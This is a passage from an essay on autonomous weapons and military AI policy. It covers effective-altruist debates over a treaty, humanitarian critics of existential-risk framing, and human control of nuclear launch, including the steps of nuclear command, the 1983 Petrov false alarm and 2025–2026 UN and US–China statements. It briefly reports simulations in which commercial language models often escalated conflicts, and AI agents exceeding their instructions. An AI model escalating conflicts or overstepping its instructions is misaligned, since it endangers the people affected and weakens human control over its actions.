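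On Aguirre's lowest figures, more lives would be saved than lost, 650,000 against 500,000. But Bogosian suggested middle values of four billion deaths and a 10% chance of war. With those values, a 10% increase in the risk, from 10% to 11%, would add 40 million expected deaths, and a rise of about 0.016 percentage points would cancel out the lives saved. By the end of the exchange, Bogosian agreed that the nuclear risk was much more important than some of the direct effects he had been counting.

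### Doubts about law and influence

Some readers accepted that the weapons were dangerous but doubted that regulation would help. Rival governments can agree only on fairly simple rules and will look for ways around them, so there may be no rule that is both acceptable and useful. One reader thought that even requiring a human in the loop might change nothing in practice. Another believed that most new regulation did more harm than good, and complained that FLI was making viral videos without having shown that a treaty would help.

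These readers also feared that a bad treaty would make it harder to govern AGI. If governments imposed a costly and pointless rule on military AI, companies would resist the next rule, and the people who had campaigned for the first would lose credibility. The readers wanted to see a workable proposal before a public campaign.

Aguirre answered that armed forces would have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not anyone campaigned, so the choice was between policies. He thought a policy on these weapons should be compared with arms control treaties rather than rules for industry, and cited the Biological Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty, which he said had made the world safer with few drawbacks. A critic replied that the space treaty was ambiguous and discouraged people from mining asteroids. Aguirre also doubted that governments had a fixed amount of goodwill that could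 run out, and expected one agreement to make the next easier, though neither side offered much evidence on that point.

He did outline a possible treaty. Governments would first ban weapons that were easy to abuse and of little military value to major powers, such as the drones in *Slaughterbots*. They would leave most defensive systems alone, negotiate over the cases in between, and agree on ways to track the permitted weapons and identify who had used them. This answered the complaint that FLI had no proposal of its own, but it left the hardest cases unresolved.

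Aguirre had also heard people argue that campaigning would antagonise the US military and government and so reduce the community's influence on other matters. He called this "terribly misguided". He wrote that limits on autonomous weapons would serve American security, and that officials were making mistakes partly because they heard too little from people who understood AI. He added that neither the government nor the armed forces had a single view. This is a reasonable case for speaking up, but it does not show how officials treat groups that campaign against them. The risk of antagonising officials matters most to people who rely on private access to them.

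### Founders Pledge and the case for a different remedy

Effective altruists commonly judge a cause by how much is at stake, how far extra effort can help, and how few others are working on it. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons did well on all three. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Christian Ruhl (2022) agreed about the stakes and the neglect but not about the treaty. He wrote the report for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and posted it on the forum in May 2022.

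Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that could make great-power war, nuclear war and AGI accidents more likely. Machines would speed up decisions, and people might trust their output too readily (automation bias). More complicated systems would fail in more ways, and military competition could lead developers to neglect safety. The report also covers software that warns of attacks or advises commanders.

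Ruhl argued that the largest organisations in the field concentrated on humanitarian questions, leaving few people and little money for these strategic ones. He considered a treaty ban the most widely advocated remedy but not the most tractable. He advised donors to fund research and confidence-building measures, which are practical steps states take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. He also advised them to focus on the countries most likely to build and use the weapons, possibly starting with talks between two governments, and to worry less about including every country.

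This approach avoids the consensus rule in Geneva, but an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not bind the smaller states that make and export armed drones. Confidence-building measures also do not normally prohibit a weapon, so a government could keep using a border sentry gun.

Founders Pledge followed this advice. In October 2022 it launched a fund for global catastrophic risks, with autonomous weapons in its scope (Ruhl, 2022, *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*). It also held a workshop on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and AI-enabled systems. Its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* opens with an imagined crisis in the South China Sea, where China has deployed uncrewed vessels and aircraft and the United States sends a carrier group in response to harassment of the Philippines.

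Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's head of research, reviewed the results in *What happens when war gets automated?* four years after the report. The fund had paid for dialogues between American and Chinese representatives before the two countries' presidents said that humans should control nuclear launches. Lerner credits years of "patient, often boring work" for that commitment. The timing suggests the dialogues may have helped, but Founders Pledge was judging its own grants, and other people were working towards the same commitment.

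### Attention to the issue in 2025 and 2026

The forum's list of posts roughly shows how much attention effective altruists have paid to the subject more recently. It includes only one post from 2025, about the UN talks, which received six points. By the end of May, it had fifteen posts from 2026. The six with the most points, between 13 and 80, were all about the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Rorvig's survey of research on whether military AI leads to wars, the question at the centre of Aguirre's argument, received seven points and no comments.

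Members of the forum seem to have taken more interest in autonomous weapons when a frontier AI company was involved. But the list includes only tagged posts, and points measure interest in a post, not how its readers would divide money between causes.

Outside effective altruism, the Global Challenges Foundation gave military AI its own chapter in its 2026 report on catastrophic risks. Denise Garcia's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) warns of miscalculation, unintended escalation, and states losing confidence that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Like much of Ruhl's work, it is about how AI affects the decisions of commanders and governments, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would largely leave unregulated.

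## Humanitarian critics of speculative risk, 2023 to 2026

Effective altruists had asked whether autonomous weapons threatened enough people to deserve their attention. From 2023, researchers who study AI's existing harms and human rights groups, including Amnesty International, which sits on the campaign's steering committee, complained that human extinction was getting too much attention. The argument was mostly about AI in general, but it divided people who agreed about killer robots. In 2025 the campaign took up several of the issues the critics had raised.

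### Two public statements and the reaction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which has 31,810 signatures, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and build nonhuman minds that might replace them. It also mentioned propaganda and job losses, and called for independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI. It did not mention weapons, although FLI had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015.

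On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

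Some of the first objections came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. A footnote in the pause letter refers to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. On 31 March the researchers replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development. DAIR (2023) called longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms, including worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

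In June 2023, Amnesty International responded to the extinction statement in *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence*. Amnesty saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement, because the people warning about the end of civilisation were building the technology and their companies had the power to make sure it did no harm.

In autumn 2023, over 100 organisations wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about his AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In a passage that UNI Global Union quotes, they called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* (2023) lists Amnesty and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers among the signatories.

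The critics said that talk of extinction takes attention and money from present harms, hides the military uses of commercial AI, and serves the interests of AI companies. Each of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

### Attention and money

A week before the UK's 2023 AI summit, Rishi Sunak praised AI tools for catching people who cheat on benefits. In Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija answered that the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to look for fraud in child-benefit claims, and that the British welfare department had put disabled people through unfair investigations. She wanted governments to regulate such systems instead of following "alarmist narratives".

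The summit's organisers had said that they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, and that national governments and existing international talks were better placed to deal with them.

The critics could be wrong even though attention is limited. Concern about extinction may take attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or it may make people worry about AI generally, including its present harms.

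Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They surveyed 10,800 members of the public, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants saw five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that stylistic differences would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

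Headlines about catastrophe led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

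The paper's title is stronger than these results support, because failing to find a consistent effect does not prove there is none. The main results also come from separate ratings, in which a participant can call every danger serious, whereas a minister who adds one item to a summit's agenda may have to drop another. Five headlines are a much weaker influence than months of news coverage. Participants were especially worried about bias, misinformation and job losses, but Hoes and Gilardi did not report separate results for military targeting, the issue that matters most to the campaign.

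*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, interprets the experiments similarly. They are evidence against the simple idea that individuals get distracted, but they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

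Institutions' actions in 2023 only partly support the critics. In October President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of very powerful models. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years that August, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021, so its annual support rose by about 65%. The summit fits the critics' account better, since three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers and one was about democracy, human rights and fairness. None of this shows what governments and funders would have done without the two statements.

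### Military surveillance and targeting

Other critics thought the discussion focused on the wrong military danger. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that policymakers worried mainly about a hypothetical danger, that AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while armed forces were already using AI for surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets, with lives at stake. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and Meredith Whittaker at the messaging service Signal.

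Khlaaf and her co-authors used Gaza as their main example. Israel used systems there called Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, all of which relied on personal data. Lavender classified people as civilians or militants. The researchers argued that the three systems' error-prone predictions had contributed to many civilian deaths. A human could still approve each strike, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover such systems.

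Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that none of the three was a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Their evidence that armed forces would use foundation models in the same way was weaker. It was largely proposals and advertising, such as a suggestion that OpenAI's image generator could help Pentagon computers find targets, and a contractor's offer of software that would write targeting reports from public sources. Several AI companies have since taken on defence work, which makes the warning more relevant than it was in 2024.

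They argue that a hostile government could use a commercial model to learn about people it wanted to watch or attack. Companies train these models on personal information collected from the web or bought from data brokers. An attacker can recover some of this information through carefully chosen queries, without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

If this is right, some popular safeguards do not address the danger. Biden's executive order required developers to report models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model had reached the general threshold when Khlaaf and colleagues wrote, so the rule did not apply to the systems that armies were using. Keeping a model's weights secret also does little if an attacker can extract personal data through ordinary queries. Khlaaf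 and colleagues proposed removing personal data from training, recording where data and labour come from, and possibly keeping military models separate from commercial ones.

Khlaaf and colleagues make a good case that a rule based on computing power cannot control targeting software. Their argument about enemies using commercial models is less convincing, because fragments of training data fall far short of a usable target list, and a government can buy much of the same information from brokers. They also do not establish that fear of AI-made superweapons caused the gap in the rules. Governments' own armed forces wanted targeting software, which was a simpler reason not to restrict it. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves left open whether officials had omitted these uses deliberately or had failed to consider them.

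They also shared some of the existential-risk community's fears. They cited simulations in which commercial models often escalated conflicts, and warned that similar behaviour could be disastrous in a confrontation between nuclear-armed states.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

A company that says its product might end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". A commentator in Undark argued that it costs companies much less to warn of a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm their products already cause.

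FLI faced a similar charge over the pause letter. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that the letter set priorities that benefited FLI's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation was a major FLI donor. Yet the signatories had asked companies to stop developing their most valuable products. That would be an unlikely way to promote those products, though a pause might have helped competitors that were behind.

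DAIR also argued that when people describe software as a mind, they may blame the software for what it does instead of the people who built or used it. The campaign's founders had a similar worry in 2013, when they asked who would answer for an unlawful killing by a machine. An army that blames "the AI" for bombing the wrong house benefits from the same confusion, even if no one in it believes in superintelligence.

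Volunteers who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures replied in TIME that most signatories, including themselves, were academics who did not work for AI companies. This makes it hard to dismiss the statement as a company campaign, but it does not resolve the suspicion about the executives who signed.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument about hype, which requires that talk of extinction increase excitement and investment, and that these then draw attention from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought investment, and that faster development then made more people afraid. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. Their conflict of interest is a good reason to check their claims about danger, but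 it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

### Common causes and hypothetical dangers

The volunteers also wrote that present harms and the risk of extinction have common causes, and that a "false dichotomy" between the two makes those causes harder to address. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which FLI cited in the pause letter, had argued that AI's present effects on society can make other existential risks worse. For example, false information could hamper the response to a deadly pandemic. This gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about existing systems, though perhaps only about the harms that add to that risk. They may not prioritize harms such as a disabled person being wrongly accused of fraud.

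FLI has campaigned on both. In October 2023, a week before the summit, it published a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice that called for three US policies to address current and future harms from AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, said that lethal autonomous weapons "are absolutely to be banned", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

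The critics also relied heavily on calling the danger speculative. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a Nature editorial from June 2023 that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of "actual risks". But the founders of the campaign against autonomous weapons had also asked for a ban before the danger arrived. A supporter of that ban who dismisses loss of control would therefore have to argue that it is too unlikely or too poorly understood to justify action now, not just that it lies in the future.

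That case was easier to make in early 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so researchers can examine some fears about losing control by watching how agents behave, and rely less on thought experiments. But an agent that exceeded its instructions would still be far from causing extinction, so such evidence supports the fear of losing control more than the prediction that extinction would follow.

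### Weapons as the nearer danger

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Riley Simmons-Edler and three co-authors wrote that autonomous weapons were the most immediate way AI could threaten global stability, but had recently received little attention from researchers compared with superintelligence. They argued that the danger from these weapons required fewer assumptions about future technology. Superintelligence would cause a catastrophe only if people built it and then lost control of it, while autonomous weapons would only have to replace many of the soldiers in combat, which several armed forces were already planning.

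The paper assumes, optimistically, that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Governments would still find wars politically easier if fewer of their soldiers died. Better weapons would make this problem worse. A weaker country that could not inflict casualties on an invading army of machines might turn to terrorism or attacks on civilians. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and officials would also find it harder to discover war crimes.

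The argument requires less technical progress but still assumes a good deal about politics. Bogosian had disputed its central claim, that governments are more willing to go to war when their soldiers are safer. Simmons-Edler and his co-authors have strong evidence that armies want autonomous weapons, but weaker evidence that having them will cause more wars.

They also feared for open research, because governments might restrict publications, limit foreign researchers' visas and treat machine learning as a military secret once national defence depended on it. They recalled Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War. He went on to lead the Chinese rocket programme, so the expulsion gave China the expertise that American officials had wanted to keep from it.

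They thought such restrictions would not stop the weapons anyway. The computer in one advanced American drone can perform 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls on chips began at 4,800 trillion. Limits on frontier AI chips would therefore have little effect on drone makers. They disagreed with prominent researchers cited in the paper, including Bengio, who had called for strict controls on some AI research. They recommended protecting military datasets and trained weapon models instead of closing off the field.

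The paper's ideal is an international ban on weapons that make lethal decisions without a human directly involved at the moment of firing. But the major powers had already committed to autonomous weapons, so its other proposals assume there will be no full ban. Armies would keep human soldiers alongside the machines, governments would disclose how autonomous their weapons are, and independent observers would be allowed to see how the weapons are used.

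### The campaign's "pipeline of harm"

The campaign's wider mandate of 2025 covers targeting software, systems that support commanders' decisions and, more generally, the automation of harm by armed forces and groups. The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, described autonomous weapons as the endpoint of a "pipeline of harm". According to Stop Killer Robots, the pipeline begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent. Others misuse the data to control people or feed it into algorithms that can eventually pick out individuals as targets.

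An app might record where its users go to show them advertisements. A government could buy the records and use software to mark anyone who often visits a certain neighbourhood as a suspected fighter. An officer could then approve an attack on one of them, or an autonomous drone could carry it out. A treaty on autonomous weapons would apply only to the drone. Khlaaf and colleagues had described much the same connection a year earlier, calling AI a link between commercial personal data and weapons' target lists.

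The campaign's term "digital dehumanisation" describes what is wrong at each stage. It extends the dignity argument to cases where a human makes the final decision, because the officer in the example knows the victim only as a pattern in the records. The term also applies at borders. DAIR had already said in 2023 that immigrants facing "digital border walls" should have a say in how governments regulate AI.

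The term is broad enough to cover a border officer who uses software to compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph, because the officer is also acting on data about a person. Few people would compare that to a drone strike. To decide which uses are unacceptable, the campaign still needs other standards, such as how serious the harm is, how often the software errs and whether the person can appeal.

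The campaign has begun to work with groups that know the earlier stages of the pipeline. During the UN's consultations in New York in May 2025, it held an event on biometric surveillance and predictive software with Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and the ICRC. In October Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, joined a panel the campaign organised with Austria. Van Rooijen wrote that the campaign did not want to become the expert on every stage and that a treaty on autonomous weapons remained its main objective. Even so, the complaint about limited attention also applies to the campaign, because its staff is small and work on data brokers or border software leaves it less time to persuade governments to negotiate the treaty.

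### "Existential dangers"

By November 2026 humanitarian groups were using some of the language they had criticised. In a joint appeal to the Geneva conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and the campaign called autonomous weapons "potentially catastrophic". In the same appeal, Verity Coyle used the phrase "existential dangers" and Amnesty's Carolyn Horn warned of "devastating consequences for humanity".

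Amnesty had objected to talk of "existential threats" from AI only three years earlier. Horn might reply that armies are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons, which she said were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". That would answer the charge that the weapons are speculative, but not the charge that harm on the scale of humanity is speculative. The dangers listed in the appeal were unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias, the loss of accountability, and weaker legal protection for civilians. These are serious, but none is a risk of extinction or permanent collapse, and the three organisations did not explain how they could lead to either.

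## Human control of nuclear launch as common ground, 2017 to 2026

Nuclear war fits the phrase "existential dangers" better than armed drones do. It is also the subject on which the two movements most easily agree, since both want a rule that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to launch. Humanitarian campaigners see a launch as the largest decision to kill that anyone can make, so they want a person to make it and answer for it. Existential-risk researchers want to prevent the deaths and fear that a machine could start a war by mistake.

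In their chapter, Maas and colleagues judged drone swarms unlikely to cause a global catastrophe and nuclear weapons much more likely to. They cite estimates that the atomic bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, and that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million in the countries it targeted. Smoke from a hundred bombs dropped on cities might also cut harvests enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation, though some scientists dispute the climate models. Some analyses suggest that humanity would survive even a war that killed over 90% of people, so it is debatable whether nuclear war is an existential risk in the strict sense. Garcia considers bringing AI into nuclear command the most serious long-term risk in military decision-making.

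### Where AI could enter the chain of command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems and people that warn of an attack, carry a leader's orders and prevent anyone else from using the weapons. It differs by country. Britain has only submarine-based nuclear weapons, and its command system does not support conventional operations, whereas China has land- and sea-based forces that can serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. NC3 involves roughly six steps, and AI could be used in any of them.

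| Step | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight | Pick out a launch from noisy data |
| Warning | Officers judge whether the signal is a missile | Score or dismiss alarms |
| Assessment | Analysts compare the alarm with other intelligence | Combine reports and estimate the enemy's intentions |
| Advice | Commanders give the leader options | Draw up target lists and recommend an option |
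| Decision | The leader orders an attack or waits | Order the attack |
| Transmission | Crews receive the order, check it and carry it out | Route and authenticate messages |

The rule both movements support applies directly to the fifth step, but the best-known near miss happened at an earlier one. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers indicated an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

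Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have had only minutes to act on his answer. If software had done his job and passed the alarm on as genuine, a human would still have made the final decision, but with worse information.

Most alarms from a nuclear warning system are likely to be false because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm would then have only about a 1% chance of being genuine. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might rise to one in a thousand, an alarm would have about a 91% chance of being genuine. A false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis because an officer would have good reason to believe it.

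Better software could reduce the number of false alarms, but officers might trust it too much, a problem known as automation bias. Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers believe one in a hundred of them, an average of 0.1 believed false alarms per decade. If a new system produced only two, but its good record led officers to believe one in ten, the average would rise to 0.2. Nobody knows the real rates, so a more accurate system could make a mistaken launch either more or less likely.

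Time affects both problems. Petrov could check the satellite warning against ground radar, but radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. An officer who has to answer sooner may have to do so without radar. Faster analysis could in principle give a leader more time to think, unless military planners use the minutes saved to demand an earlier decision. Maas and colleagues also warn that extra safety systems sometimes raise the overall risk, because they make the whole system harder to understand and encourage people to rely on it.

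### Six pathways to escalation

The chapter distinguishes intentional escalation, in which a state knowingly escalates because it expects to gain, from three unintentional kinds. Inadvertent escalation follows from wrong information, as might have happened in 1983. In catalytic escalation, a third party tricks or provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. Accidental escalation results from some combination of human and machine failures, without a deliberate and informed decision to launch.

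Maas and colleagues then describe six ways in which AI could lead to one or more of these:

1. AI takes over nuclear decisions. It might authorise a launch or, after a human has ordered one, choose the targets without supervision.
2. AI speeds up a conflict, so that people have less time to decide. Even mistaken beliefs about what an enemy's AI can do might push leaders into acting hastily.
3. AI fails in systems on which the nuclear forces depend, such as electricity grids, intelligence computers or the vehicles that carry warheads.
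4. AI-made disinformation confuses leaders during a crisis, or helps a third party to deceive them.
5. AI helps hackers attack nuclear command. A state might also misread an attack on equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces as preparation for a nuclear strike.
6. AI weakens a country's confidence that it could retaliate. If naval drones could track its submarines, for instance, it might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis.

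A rule about who decides to launch covers only part of the first pathway, because target selection might still be unsupervised. In the other five, a human can make the final decision and still make the wrong one. For example, AI-guided submarine hunters could comply fully with the rule and still make nuclear war more likely.

The six scenarios are hypothetical, and the chapter does not estimate their likelihood. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said there was still a shortage of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Simulations using language models are one way to study the question, and some of those cited by critics of military AI found that commercial models often escalated conflicts. These simulations are better evidence of the advice a model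 might give than of the chance of war, since no real leader has to accept the advice or live with the result.

Maas and colleagues found that few states were seriously considering automated nuclear launch, the most obvious danger. Senior American defence officials had ruled it out, though some commentators wanted the United States to build such a system. China's military AI programmes did not appear to focus on it. There were also technical obstacles, such as a shortage of reliable images for training software to find mobile missile launchers.

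The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic nuclear launch system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to be switched on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal with only a few human operators involved. One argument for such a system is that leaders have less reason to launch at the first warning if they know their country can retaliate after their deaths. The danger is that the sensors could be wrong just when communications also fail.

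### Statements and bills, 2017 to 2024

FLI has campaigned for divestment from nuclear weapons makers and honoured people who stopped a launch. In 2017 it gave its first annual award, posthumously, to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 2023 it released a short film about AI escalating a crisis into nuclear war.

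In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to bar the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control. The campaign uses the standard of meaningful human control for conventional weapons. For nuclear weapons, it raises the question of how much the person has to understand, which a simpler "human decides" rule avoids.

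On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) later quoted these words. Founders Pledge's head of research credited the commitment partly to years of unofficial dialogue, some of which his organisation had funded.

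France and Britain used a broader formula, describing their long-standing policy as maintaining "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends human involvement to the steps before the decision, including Petrov's assessment of the missile warning. "Involvement" is vague, though, and could mean anything from checking the raw sensor data to glancing at a summary.

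### The General Assembly's resolution of 2025

In October 2025 six countries without nuclear weapons proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists them as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

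The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they would implement them. It also asked governments to develop confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums.

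Besides the risk of a machine ordering a launch, the Assembly was concerned about distorted decision-making, less time to respond, hacking, automation bias, and AI "hallucinations", meaning false output that looks plausible. It also saw possible benefits, such as using AI to verify that states were disarming. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands", and this one sets up no inspections.

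The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of them have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. So none of the four governments whose commitments the Assembly noted in the text voted for it.

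The vote is poor evidence that these governments want machines to launch their weapons. The Assembly also declared that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. Governments that intend to keep their arsenals had reason to object to that. They may also have disliked the request to publish details of their command policies. The demand for human control also covered the whole command system, not only the decision to launch.

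Other votes on the same day also suggest that diplomats treated human control of nuclear launch partly as a question about disarmament. A resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 6 with seven abstentions, and neither Britain nor France opposed it or abstained. The resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons passed by 119 to 45, with almost the same support as the 118 votes for the resolution on nuclear command. The totals do not prove that the same countries voted for both nuclear resolutions.

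The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) likewise describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The sponsors did at least secure another discussion, because the Assembly put the subject on its 2026 agenda.

### Steps taken in 2026

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended their review conference in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. Most of the year's progress on AI came from national statements and talks between the United States and China.

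In October India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. This wording is close to the American and Chinese wording of 2024, and neither covers the information on which the decision is based.

At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help with some of the dangers that a launch rule doesn't cover. If AI agents broke into a power grid or a military network, the country responsible could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack, though the other side would still have to believe it. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China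 AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu said the important details were what counted as an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) connected these talks to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. She did not regard either as arms control because neither provides for verification or enforcement. The Straits Times also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

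Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "superintelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi proposed the two countries work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

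If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement did. But it is weaker in two ways. In Bessent's wording, the machine makes the decision and the human is "involved", whereas Biden and Xi had said humans would control the decision. The understanding is also known only from officials' descriptions of a conversation, since VOA found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

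### Risk reduction and abolition

The agreement between the two movements depends on treating human control of nuclear launch as a minimum requirement. A supporter of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons could accept that requirement and still object that it leaves the weapons in place. Humans ordered every nuclear attack so far, and the missiles in today's arsenals would kill just as many people if a president launched them after careful thought as if a machine did.

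The dignity argument strengthens this objection. Peter Asaro argues that whoever uses force must consider the lives at stake, and nobody can consider a million people individually. A nuclear launch by a human comes no closer to treating its victims as persons than many autonomous attacks would. So someone who takes the argument seriously has reason to oppose nuclear weapons altogether, and might fear that praise for "human control" makes keeping them look responsible.

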